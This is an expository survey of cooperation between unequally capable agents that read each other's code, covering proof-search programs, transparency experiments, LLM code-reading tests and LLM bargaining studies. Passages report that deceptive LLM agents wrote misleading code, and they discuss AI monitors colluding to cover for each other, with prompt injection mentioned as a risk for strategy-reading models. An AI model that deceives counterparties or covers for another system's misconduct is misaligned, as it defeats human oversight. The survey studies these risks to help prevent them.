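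Gilboa and Samet's blackmail relies on a dominant strategy that may therefore not exist if the weaker party can use any ordinary program. Disclosure can partly make up for this. If the weaker party publishes a small program like the four-state automaton, the stronger party can work out its best reply directly and see which terms it must meet.

Long-run averages don't reflect how long the stronger party takes to learn, and real interactions may end before it finishes. If a party with *n* states stores *n* random coin tosses, no opponent has an advantage in the first *n* rounds, because no toss repeats. Neyman and Spencer report that if the game lasts much longer than *n* log *n* rounds, an opponent with unlimited memory can push the weaker party close to its security level. Neyman conjectures that such an opponent gains nothing in games much shorter than that. A weaker party that relies on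 a stored sequence should therefore replace it with a newly drawn one every *n* rounds, and reveal the old one, if at all, only after it stops using it.

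## Two programs that search for proofs about each other with unequal budgets

A program's memory limits how well it can follow the other's behaviour during play, while its proof budget limits what it can prove about that behaviour beforehand by reading the other's code. If two programs have very different budgets, the outcome depends mostly on what each one does when its proof search fails.

Critch and colleagues define two programs for the prisoner's dilemma that differ in this default:

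- DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one within its budget, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.
- CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that the other program will defect against it. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise it cooperates.

Both programs use a sound proof system, one that proves only true statements. A DUPOC program therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it always gets at least 1. A CUPOD program never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but it can get 0.

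The budget limits the length of a proof, not the search time. The code that Critch and colleagues published tries every string up to the permitted length, with characters drawn from a set of 100 printable characters. A budget of 10 characters allows about 10²⁰ strings, which would take more than 3,000 years to try at a billion strings a second.

### Two DUPOC programs with large budgets

A DUPOC program and its copy both cooperate if their search budget is large enough, because each finds a proof that the other cooperates. They seem to be stuck, since neither cooperates unless it finds such a proof. Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, who discussed it in small groups for about five minutes. Around 95 per cent guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

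The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof. Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove the statement itself. For two DUPOC programs, the statement is "both programs cooperate". It is easy to prove from their code that this statement is true if it has a proof, because each program would find the proof and cooperate.

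Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016) proved a bounded version, in which the proof also has to fit within the budget. The peer-reviewed version is Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. For two DUPOC programs, the argument goes roughly like this:

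1. Take a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a short proof, both programs cooperate." Logicians can build such a sentence by giving every sentence a number, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about itself.
2. Suppose this sentence has a short proof. A record of someone checking that proof, line by line, is itself a proof that the sentence has a short proof. Combined with the sentence, it yields a proof that both programs cooperate.
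3. If the combined proof fits within the budgets, each program finds it and cooperates.
4. So if the sentence has a short proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what the sentence claims, so steps 2 and 3 prove it.
5. That proof is itself short. It follows that both programs cooperate, and the whole argument, written out in full, is a proof that each program can find.

The budget appears in the proof only as a number, and the proof doesn't run either program's search, so a larger budget lengthens the proof only by the extra digits needed to write that number. A budget of a billion takes 30 binary digits, and a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333. The proof therefore fits within any budget above some threshold. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist but do not calculate them.

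Two DUPOC programs can't end up defecting in the same way, because they respond only to proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues compare this to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work.

The result also holds for programs that act at random. Suppose each program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. With large budgets, both then cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, which is 90 per cent if *q* is 0.95.

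The main practical obstacle is the search, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOC programs would cooperate in a fraction of a second if each tried the right proof first. They conjecture that a version with a better search method could run on an ordinary computer. The two programs would probably need to be written in similar ways for one search method to work on both.

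### Which budgets are large enough

Critch's theorem applies whenever both budgets are above a certain threshold, even if they are unequal. If the threshold were 10,000 characters, a program with a budget of 20,000 would cooperate with one that had a budget of a trillion. A proof that fits within the smaller budget also fits within the larger one. The stronger program gains nothing from its extra budget, and each program gets 3.

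The theorem requires each program to search for longer if the other program's code is longer, because a proof about a program has to identify that program. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so a program with a fixed budget of 20,000 symbols can't prove anything about an opponent whose shortest description takes 50,000. A budget that grows with the other program's code solves this problem, but it lets the other party decide how long the weaker program has to search.

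The programs don't need identical texts either, so they avoid the fragility of cooperating only with exact copies. The theorem applies to any two programs if each cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its own search limit, that the other cooperates.

The parties may also differ in which axioms their proofs can use. According to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, this kind of cooperation is very sensitive to the strength of each party's proof system. Even when a party is confident that two systems are both sound, its choice between them can determine whether cooperation succeeds. A large budget doesn't help if the parties' systems can't prove the facts about each other that cooperation requires.

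Some pairs of programs can cooperate without relying on Löb's theorem. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes a design in which program A tries to prove that if it cooperates, program B will too, while B tries to prove that A cooperates. This works if B knows that A cooperates only for reasons B can check. A stronger party in A's role can meet this condition by writing its code plainly.

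### When one budget is too small

Suppose the weaker party's DUPOC program has a budget below the threshold. It finds no proof, so it defects. The stronger program searches for a proof that the weaker one cooperates, but no such proof exists at any length because the weaker one defects. The stronger program therefore defects too, and each party gets 1 instead of 3.

A bigger budget for the stronger program would change nothing. It might be able to prove that the weaker program, given a larger budget, would cooperate, but DUPOC doesn't act on such proofs. The stronger party has to make its own cooperation easier to prove.

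A stronger party can make it easier for a weaker one to cooperate by sending a simpler program. A DUPOC program with enough budget also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and the proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence, so it is probably much shorter than the proof needed for another DUPOC program. So a weaker party may have enough budget to cooperate with the simple program but not with a DUPOC program.

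If the stronger party's program always cooperated, the weaker party could exploit it by changing its own code. The stronger party can avoid this with a program that stores the weaker program's text, cooperates if the text it receives is identical, and defects otherwise. It is still easy to prove things about this program, since the proof only has to compare two texts. The two programs are in equilibrium. If the weaker party changes its text, the stronger program defects and the weaker party gets at most 1. If the stronger party switches programs, it can't get more than 3, because a DUPOC program never cooperates with a defector. The stronger party could also supply the proof itself, so that the weaker one only has to check it.

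If the stronger party sends tangled code that happens to cooperate, it gets 0 and the weaker DUPOC program gets 5.

### When the default is to cooperate

CUPOD has the opposite weakness. The program that cooperated with an unconditional defector was a CUPOD program with a budget of 10 characters, which was far too small, but a stronger party can cause the same failure at almost any budget. For example, it could find a distant digit of pi that is odd, then write a program that calculates that digit and defects if it is odd. Unless there is a shortcut, a proof that this program defects has to include most of the calculation. If the CUPOD program's budget is too small for that, it cooperates and gets 0, and the stronger party gets 5. If the weaker party raises its budget, the stronger party can pick a more distant digit.

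The table shows how the weaker party's default affects both sides, with the stronger party's payoff first:

| Stronger party's program | Weaker party uses DUPOC | Weaker party uses CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and the weaker party can prove it | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperates, but the proof is too long | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Defects, but the proof is too long | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Defects, and the weaker party can prove it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

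If the weaker party plays DUPOC, the stronger party does best by cooperating in a way that the weaker party can verify. If the weaker party plays CUPOD, the stronger party does best by defecting in a way that the weaker party can't verify. Unreadable code therefore hurts its writer under DUPOC and its reader under CUPOD.

Two CUPOD programs do worse with large budgets than with very small ones. If both budgets are large, the self-referential argument works in reverse. A proof that the programs defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists, and both defect and get 1. If both budgets are very small, neither program finds a proof, so they cooperate and get 3 each. They also cooperate if only one budget is very small. The weaker program finds no proof and cooperates, so the stronger one can't prove that the weaker one defects, and it cooperates too.

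Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they reveal their inner workings to each other, the expectation of betrayal can become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that, before doing so, an institution should adopt a policy like DUPOC, under which it cooperates once it knows that the other will.

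A party too weak to prove anything must choose between always cooperating and always defecting. Against a stronger party that uses DUPOC, it gets 3 by cooperating, because DUPOC can prove that it will cooperate, and 1 by defecting. Against a stronger party that always defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better on average if more than a third of stronger parties use DUPOC and the rest always defect.

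But a stronger party has a reason not to use DUPOC against such a weak opponent. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against an unconditional defector. A party that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5. Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot with a limited budget.

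### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that with large, equal budgets, a DUPOC program defects against a CUPOD program, which cooperates. They had an argument that almost proved it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of one program produces the other, so the two should take opposite actions. A DUPOC program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The argument was incomplete because the proof system might treat the two words differently.

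Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It represents them as 0 and 1, and its axiom about them does not specify which is which. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so DUPOC's search succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible, so both fail and each program falls back on its default. DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0, whatever their shared budget. This result might not hold in a proof system that treats the actions differently.

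With large, equal budgets, the payoffs are:

| | Other party uses DUPOC | Other party uses CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC gets | 3 | 5 |
| CUPOD gets | 0 | 1 |

These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where CUPOD cooperates when it meets DUPOC and defects when it meets its copy. DUPOC gets more than CUPOD does against either program, so a party with a large budget has no reason to choose CUPOD over DUPOC if the other party will use one of the two.

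The proof requires equal budgets, and the outcome can change if the DUPOC program's budget is much larger. The CUPOD program would defect only if it could prove, within its small budget, that the DUPOC program's much longer search will fail. Known limits on proof length rule this out if the gap between the budgets is large enough, so the CUPOD program cooperates. The DUPOC program can prove this by writing out the CUPOD program's entire failed search, so it cooperates too, and each gets 3.

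A weaker party that uses CUPOD is therefore better off against a vastly stronger DUPOC program than against an equally strong one. This holds only in principle, because a CUPOD program with a budget of 100 characters searches about 10²⁰⁰ strings, and no real program could write out that search.

### Proving that a search has failed

A shorter proof that the search fails would make this cooperation more practical. Duclaux and colleagues show that such proofs can't always be short. A program could search, within some budget, for a proof that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So it defects, but no proof of this fits within its budget. A proof that the search fails would also prove that the program defects, so it must be longer than any proof the search considers.

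A larger budget gives a program an advantage, because it may let the program prove that a weaker program's search will fail. Nobody knows how much larger the budget has to be. Logicians have shown that such a proof must be at least as long as some fixed power of the weaker program's budget, but they don't know whether a proof about as long as that budget is enough.

Because of this question, Duclaux and colleagues could not settle 9 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table. In one of these, a DUPOC program meets a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. The other program cooperates with DUPOC, but only because its own proof search fails. If DUPOC can prove within its budget that the other program will cooperate, each side gets 3. If not, DUPOC defects and gets 5 while the other gets 0. The researchers assume in their experiments that such proofs don't fit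 within the budget, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

They checked their results with Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. Their code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to write. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it. Lean checks the proofs, so a reader doesn't have to trust the agents, only a library of mathematical logic and ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can check its own proofs using limited resources. Step 2 of the argument for cooperation depends on this result, which Critch and colleagues had assumed.

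Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. They thought it obvious that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough budget it defects against every program. If the program defects, the claim "if I cooperate, the other defects" is trivially true because its premise is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Since researchers misjudged a program only a few lines long, a weak agent may well make similar mistakes when reading longer programs.

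### A reader that has only a belief

A DUPOC program needs the other program's exact code. In practice, a party may know only which family of models the other belongs to, or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model such partial transparency by giving each party only a belief about how likely the other is to have submitted each program in a known set. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each program produces.

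The two parties can have different maps, so the model can represent a strong reader, whose map would identify the other program exactly, and a weak reader, whose map would produce the same belief for many different programs.

Duclaux and colleagues adapt DUPOC to beliefs by giving it a caution level. For each possible opponent, the program searches for a proof that the opponent would cooperate with it. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches the caution level. Suppose it believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the other program is DUPOC, a 25 per cent chance that it always cooperates and a 15 per cent chance that it always defects. With a caution level of 80 per cent it cooperates, and with 90 per cent it defects. Unlike ordinary DUPOC, it can get a payoff of 0, because it may cooperate with a program that always defects.

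### Changes that the other party can't see

A party has undetectable deviations if it can replace its program with one that looks the same to the other party but takes any action the party chooses. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a party can always do this, then in any equilibrium where neither party randomises over programs, its action is a best reply in the ordinary game. If its action were not a best reply, it could switch to a look-alike program that takes a better one. The other program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the party would gain by switching.

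The theorem applies to each party separately, so it covers the case where only one can read the other's code. If the weaker party can't tell the stronger party's programs apart, the stronger party defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so the weaker one does too and each gets 1, as with one-way simulation.

A party that can't prove anything has no stable way to cooperate. If it cooperates by default, a stronger DUPOC program will cooperate with it, but the stronger party does better to switch to a program that defects, and the weaker party can't detect the switch. The stronger party also loses by this, since both would prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, but it can't credibly commit to cooperating with a party that can't read its program.

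The theorem requires a look-alike for every program and every action, but a single look-alike is enough to destroy a particular deal if it defects where the original cooperated. A weak reader doesn't have to tell all programs apart to escape the theorem. With eight programs and two actions, each belief must cover at least two programs, one that cooperates and one that defects, so the theorem can apply only if the reader forms at most four different beliefs.

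A weak DUPOC program divides the other party's programs into those it can prove will cooperate with it and all the rest. The proof system is sound, so no defector can get into the first group. A stronger party that has submitted a provably cooperative program therefore can't switch to defection without being noticed, even if the weaker party understands very little else. A weak CUPOD program divides programs into proven defectors and the rest, which include defectors whose proofs of defection are too long for it to find. A stronger party could switch to one of these without being noticed.

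Tests that cover only some situations have the same problem. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a party tested on only some questions can change its behaviour on every other question without the tester noticing.

A program that is weak at reading code loses less in games where the other player's best reply does not harm it. For example, if two parties only want to meet at the same place, neither gains by secretly going elsewhere. The theorem still allows them to meet, even if neither can read the other's code.

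### The transparency experiments

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation. They used eight programs: DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and four that simulate the other program against a fixed opponent and react to the result. One of these four copies whatever the other program does to an unconditional cooperator. The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

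With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. The parties always cooperate in the first, never cooperate in the second, and both cooperate with probability 11/18 in the third. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every equilibrium with full cooperation, and each party uses it with probability at least 1/9 in those equilibria.

The researchers simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common, to see which equilibrium a population would reach. All 1,000 populations started from random mixtures and ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and the program that copies.

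They then varied the transparency level, which is the share of uncertainty about the other's program that a party's belief removes on average. At 0, a party learns nothing, and at 1 it knows the program exactly. A level of 0.5 is like narrowing eight equally likely programs down to about three. They used two kinds of transparency map, one that tends to confuse programs that behave alike and one that tends to confuse programs whose code looks alike. For each caution level, they tried transparency levels in steps of 0.01.

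Full cooperation appeared abruptly. Below a critical level of transparency it was never an equilibrium, and at or above that level every simulated population reached it:

| Caution level | Critical transparency, similar behaviour | Critical transparency, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

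Cautious programs need more transparency before they cooperate, and programs that insist on certainty need full transparency. Below the critical level of transparency, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycled without settling, and both parties cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

The single threshold depends on whether proofs that a search has failed fit within the budget, which is unsettled. If they do, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cautious programs can also cooperate at some low levels of transparency, with gaps in between where full cooperation is impossible. The eight programs are also a small sample of what a party could submit. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the order of the outcomes is the same, but the populations might develop differently because the temptation to defect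 against a cooperator is greater.

Both parties in the experiments always had the same transparency map, caution level and proof budget, so the experiments didn't test unequal transparency. The theorem on undetectable deviations shows that averaging the two parties' transparency levels would be misleading. In the experiment with similar behaviour, full cooperation is an equilibrium at a caution level of 0.8 if both parties have a transparency of 0.5. If one has 0 and the other has 1, the average is the same but mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

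Between these extremes, the weaker reader's caution level probably matters most. A program that needs to be 80 per cent sure won't cooperate if it is less sure than that, however well the other program reads it. The weaker program could lower its caution level, but then it would cooperate with more programs that might defect.

Duclaux and colleagues study when cooperation arises, partly to help developers prevent it. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misconduct. If each system gains by reporting the other but both prefer that neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperating means covering for each other. The theorem suggests that a developer doesn't have to stop both systems from reading each other. A deal to stay silent isn't stable if one system can't tell whether the other's program would report it, even if the other system can read its program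 perfectly.

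## Language models that read and write each other's strategies

The programs in the previous section cooperate only after they find a proof. A language model can instead read another party's code the way a programmer does and judge what it will probably do. It needs no shared proof system and can cope with unfamiliar styles of code, but it makes mistakes, and weaker models make more. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well twelve models read strategies, then had models write their own.

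### A reading test

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, SPARC, uses 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs average 76 lines and come from a public library named after Robert Axelrod, who in 1980 invited researchers to enter such programs in a tournament. A model receives the code of one program and has to predict whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The correct answer comes from running the program.

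Each model took the test in two ways. In the zero-shot version, it had to answer yes or no immediately. In the other version, it first reasoned through the code step by step. The researchers also prepared a copy of each program with random strings in place of the names of variables, functions and classes, so that a name like "TitForTat" could not give the strategy away. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models:

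| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, step by step | Random names, immediate answer | Random names, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.4% | 75.1% | 43.6% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2% | 82.2% | 60.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | – | 84.2% | – |

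The last row has gaps because o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering even when it isn't prompted to.

When the models answer immediately on the original code, the best scores 47 points higher than the worst, and Mistral Small does worse than a coin toss. The gap shrinks to about 12 points once the weaker models reason step by step. So a weaker party can make up much of the difference by spending more time on the code, which takes little compute for programs this short.

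Random names lowered accuracy slightly on average, and removing only the comments and class names made no significant difference. But some weaker models lost much more than the stronger ones. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points and GPT-4.1 lost 1, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from about 12 points to about 19. A stronger party can therefore use an automatic renaming tool to make its code harder for a weak reader to understand, with little effect on a strong reader.

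The models were also significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that make random choices. The right answer for these programs depends partly on luck, so not every error is a misreading. For example, a program that defects at random 5 per cent of the time will still cooperate in all ten rounds about 60 per cent of the time. Even so, a party that wants weak readers to believe it will cooperate should avoid random choices where it can.

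### How accurate a reader has to be

Suppose a weaker party asks a model whether the stronger party's program will cooperate, then cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if no. Let *e* be the probability that the model is wrong, whichever program the stronger party sends. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a stronger party that sends a cooperating program gets 3 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 3 × (1 − *e*). If it sends a defecting program, it gets 1 when the model is right and 5 when it is wrong, an average of 1 + 4*e*. Cooperating has the higher average if *e* is below 2/7, so the model has to be right more than about 71 per cent of the time.

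Six of the twelve models met this standard on the original code when they answered immediately, and all twelve met it when they reasoned first. When the code used random names, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 Nano fell below it even with step-by-step reasoning. If a weaker party relied on either of them, the stronger party would do better by defecting.

But the test is easier than a real encounter. The library's strategies weren't written to fool a reader, and the models may have seen many of them during training. The strategies also don't read their opponent's code, so a model doesn't have to work out how a program would respond to a particular reader. Most importantly, a stronger party in a real encounter can choose which program to send, so a reader that is right about 80 per cent of ordinary programs could be wrong about every program that party sends.

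### Programs written for a rival to read

In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs and revise them after seeing the opponent's. A run lasted ten meta-rounds. In each, both agents described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a game. From the second meta-round on, each agent saw the other's previous program and the results so far. Each program also received the other's current code while they played. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

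One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that always holds one red and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means collecting only coins of one's own colour.

Each agent followed one of three instructions. Payoff maximisers were told to get the highest score they could. Cooperative agents had the same goal but were told to pursue it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and to defend themselves if necessary. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent when it helped them, and were told that the opponent would see their code.

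Deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents in either game. All three types did best against cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the other two types. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers did best overall.

The deceptive agents did try to deceive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another model, GPT-4o, classify the programs, and it found frequent feints only in those written by deceptive agents. But GPT-4o could also read each agent's natural-language plan, which the opponent never saw, so its count partly reflects what the agents intended.

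One deceptive agent correctly noted that its opponent in the Coin Game followed a fixed rule and hardly examined anyone else's code. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program has neutral function names but no decoy, and its prediction loop is easy to see. The program also appears to mix up the two coins when predicting, so it expects the opponent to prefer the wrong colour.

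The programs examined each other's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards, while the agents kept adapting to what they had seen in earlier meta-rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move. A party that reads code badly may therefore lose less in a long series of dealings, because it can respond to what the other party has done.

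All of these agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2, so the experiment did not test the effect of a gap in ability. Deception through code works only if the writer can produce something that the reader misunderstands, and here the reader was always as capable as the writer. The results might be very different if Kimi K2 had to read programs written by a much stronger model.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate populations in which the more successful types of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents. These populations, too, contained only Kimi K2 agents.

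In a smaller experiment with a looser form of copy-matching, two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was to cooperate if the other's code was similar enough to its own. The agents did not agree on a text first. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the same model wrote both programs from the same instructions, so they were likely to be similar. A weaker model might write in a different style, and a stronger one could imitate that style and add a line that defects.

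### Models as interpreters

The weights of a neural network are millions of numbers that another agent can't make sense of. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code and use language models as approximate interpreters. One agent's code stays fixed while a model reads it and writes a strategy in response. The system runs the new code, and the model revises it based on the payoffs and any bugs. Then the agents swap roles.

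Lin and colleagues report that the method solves several coordination games and a cooperative task in which agents collect food on a grid. The feedback should especially help weak readers, because a model that misreads the other agent's code can discover its mistake from the payoffs. But neither side gains by misleading the other in games of pure coordination. In other settings, a stronger party with a reason to deceive could write code that behaves well during these trial runs, like the AI assistant that can recognise a test.

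Strategies can also be written in plain language. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a post announcing a tournament, invites people to submit a few paragraphs describing how their agent behaves. In each round, one player, the dictator, divides a sum between itself and a recipient. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both strategies and then makes the dictator's decision. Every strategy plays against every other one, sometimes as the dictator and sometimes as the recipient.

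Each player's payoff is the logarithm of its share, so an extra dollar is worth more to a player that has little. Suppose two players take turns as dictator and each keeps $90 out of $100 on its turn. Getting $90 half the time and $10 the other half is then worth only as much as always getting $30. Both players would do better by splitting the money evenly every time, but in any single round the dictator does better by keeping more. Each player therefore benefits if the other, when it is dictator, can predict that a favour will be returned.

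A commenter on the post expected the contest to turn into prompt injection, where the winning entry is whatever text makes the model that reads it act in the writer's interest. According to a reply, the organisers review entries by hand and reject clear attempts at this. The commenter also suggested going back to programs that examine each other, but was told that this had proved unworkable because a program complex enough to analyse others is too hard for them to analyse.

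A program that compares texts or searches for proofs may fail to understand another party's strategy, but reading it can't change the program's goal. A language model can also follow instructions hidden in the strategy. When a weak model has to read a strategy from a much stronger party, it is safer if the model only answers one narrow question, such as whether the other side will cooperate, and a fixed rule makes the decision based on that answer. The stronger party can still try to manipulate the answer, but it can't make the weaker party do anything the rule doesn't allow.

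### A stronger and a weaker reader of the same code

None of these experiments lets two models of different strength read each other's code. The closest is *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), which gave models of unequal ability the code of the same fixed opponents. Five models, from GPT-5 down to much weaker ones, wrote programs to beat 20 opponents in four games, including one between snakes on a board and one between robot tanks. Each model had five rounds to improve its program and saw the results after each round.

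The models played under three conditions. In the first, they knew only the rules of the game. In the second, they also had a reconstruction of the opponent's code, which a model had made by watching the opponent play. In the third, they had the opponent's real source code. All five won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and most often with the real code.

GPT-5, the strongest reader of the three models, gained a lot at first from reading its opponents' code. This advantage faded over the five rounds because GPT-5 also found good counter-strategies by experimenting without the code. The advantage lasted for the weaker readers, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, because their programs barely improved without the code.

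Rahmani and colleagues also found that each model tended to gain most against the opponents it did worst against without the code. This is weaker evidence, because the gain is the win rate with the code minus the win rate without it, so a model that does badly without the code by chance appears to gain more. The trend over the five rounds doesn't depend on this comparison.

The opponents in these games were existing programs that never changed and never read the challenger's code. The results therefore show what a fixed program loses when a rival reads it, but not what happens if the program's owner can respond.

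Refusing to show code also protects a party less against a model that is good at working out a program from its behaviour. In the main part of the study, twelve models watched 75 hidden programs play, wrote test opponents for them and tried to reproduce their behaviour. Each model started from a simple program and was scored on how much of the difference between that program's actions and the hidden program's it removed. Of the twelve, GPT-5 did best, removing 72 per cent of the difference, and GPT-oss-120b did worst, removing 34 per cent. GPT-5.5 reached 83 per cent with a better coding tool and more reasoning effort.

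The hidden programs had up to 443 lines, compared with 278 for the longest in SPARC, and the models had to reconstruct them without seeing any code. The SPARC scores of models from 2024 and 2025 therefore probably understate how well current models can read a short strategy.

Secrecy won't protect a weaker party for long if that party plays many rounds against a strong model, just as it won't protect a finite automaton that faces an unlimited player. The weaker party has much more to gain from seeing the stronger party's code than from hiding its own.

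### Bargaining between unequal models

More experiments have paired strong and weak models in bargaining, where the agents exchange messages instead of code. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate prices for real products such as electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent was given its user's budget, the seller's agent was given the wholesale cost, and both were given the retail price. They had up to 30 rounds to agree. Neither agent had access to the other's code or instructions.

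DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest negotiators, so Zhu and colleagues used deals between two copies of it as the baseline. They then replaced one side with a weaker model and compared the average price over 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed:

| Weaker model | As seller, it gets | As buyer, it pays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.1% less | 2.1% more |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% less | 2.1% more |
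| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6.9% less | 1.1% more |

These percentages are changes in price, and the percentage effect on a seller's profit is larger. If an item costs the seller 72 dollars and would have sold for 100, selling it for 14 per cent less halves the profit.

The weaker models in this study are now old, but the gap also appears between newer ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price, 20 dollars. A broken bicycle sold to the same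 buyer for 65 dollars with Opus as the seller and 38 dollars with Haiku.

The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not notice that they got worse deals. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made for them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. This was a pilot with Anthropic's own models and staff, but it suggests that a weaker party can't count on noticing worse deals and so needs to decide in advance how much to disclose.

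The evidence on capability is mixed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, finds that more capable models realise more of the possible gains and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) finds no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining performance. Size is only a rough measure of ability, however, and the Gemini models in that study did improve with size.

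The MERIT study also found that buyers closed more deals and generally did better when they could use deception. Deceptive agents gained little in the open-source games, where the opponent could read their code. The games and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that lying is harder when the other side can read the plan.

### Disclosing a budget or a preference

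In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the buyers were told not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then raised their offers towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. The largest budget was 20 per cent above the retail price, so a buyer could lose far more this way than the 1 or 2 per cent that a weaker model cost it in other deals. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid like this.

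The safest approach for a weaker buyer is therefore to leave its budget out of the negotiating model's instructions and have a simple program reject any price above that budget. The seller may still learn something from the rejections, but it can't get the model to reveal a number the model doesn't have.

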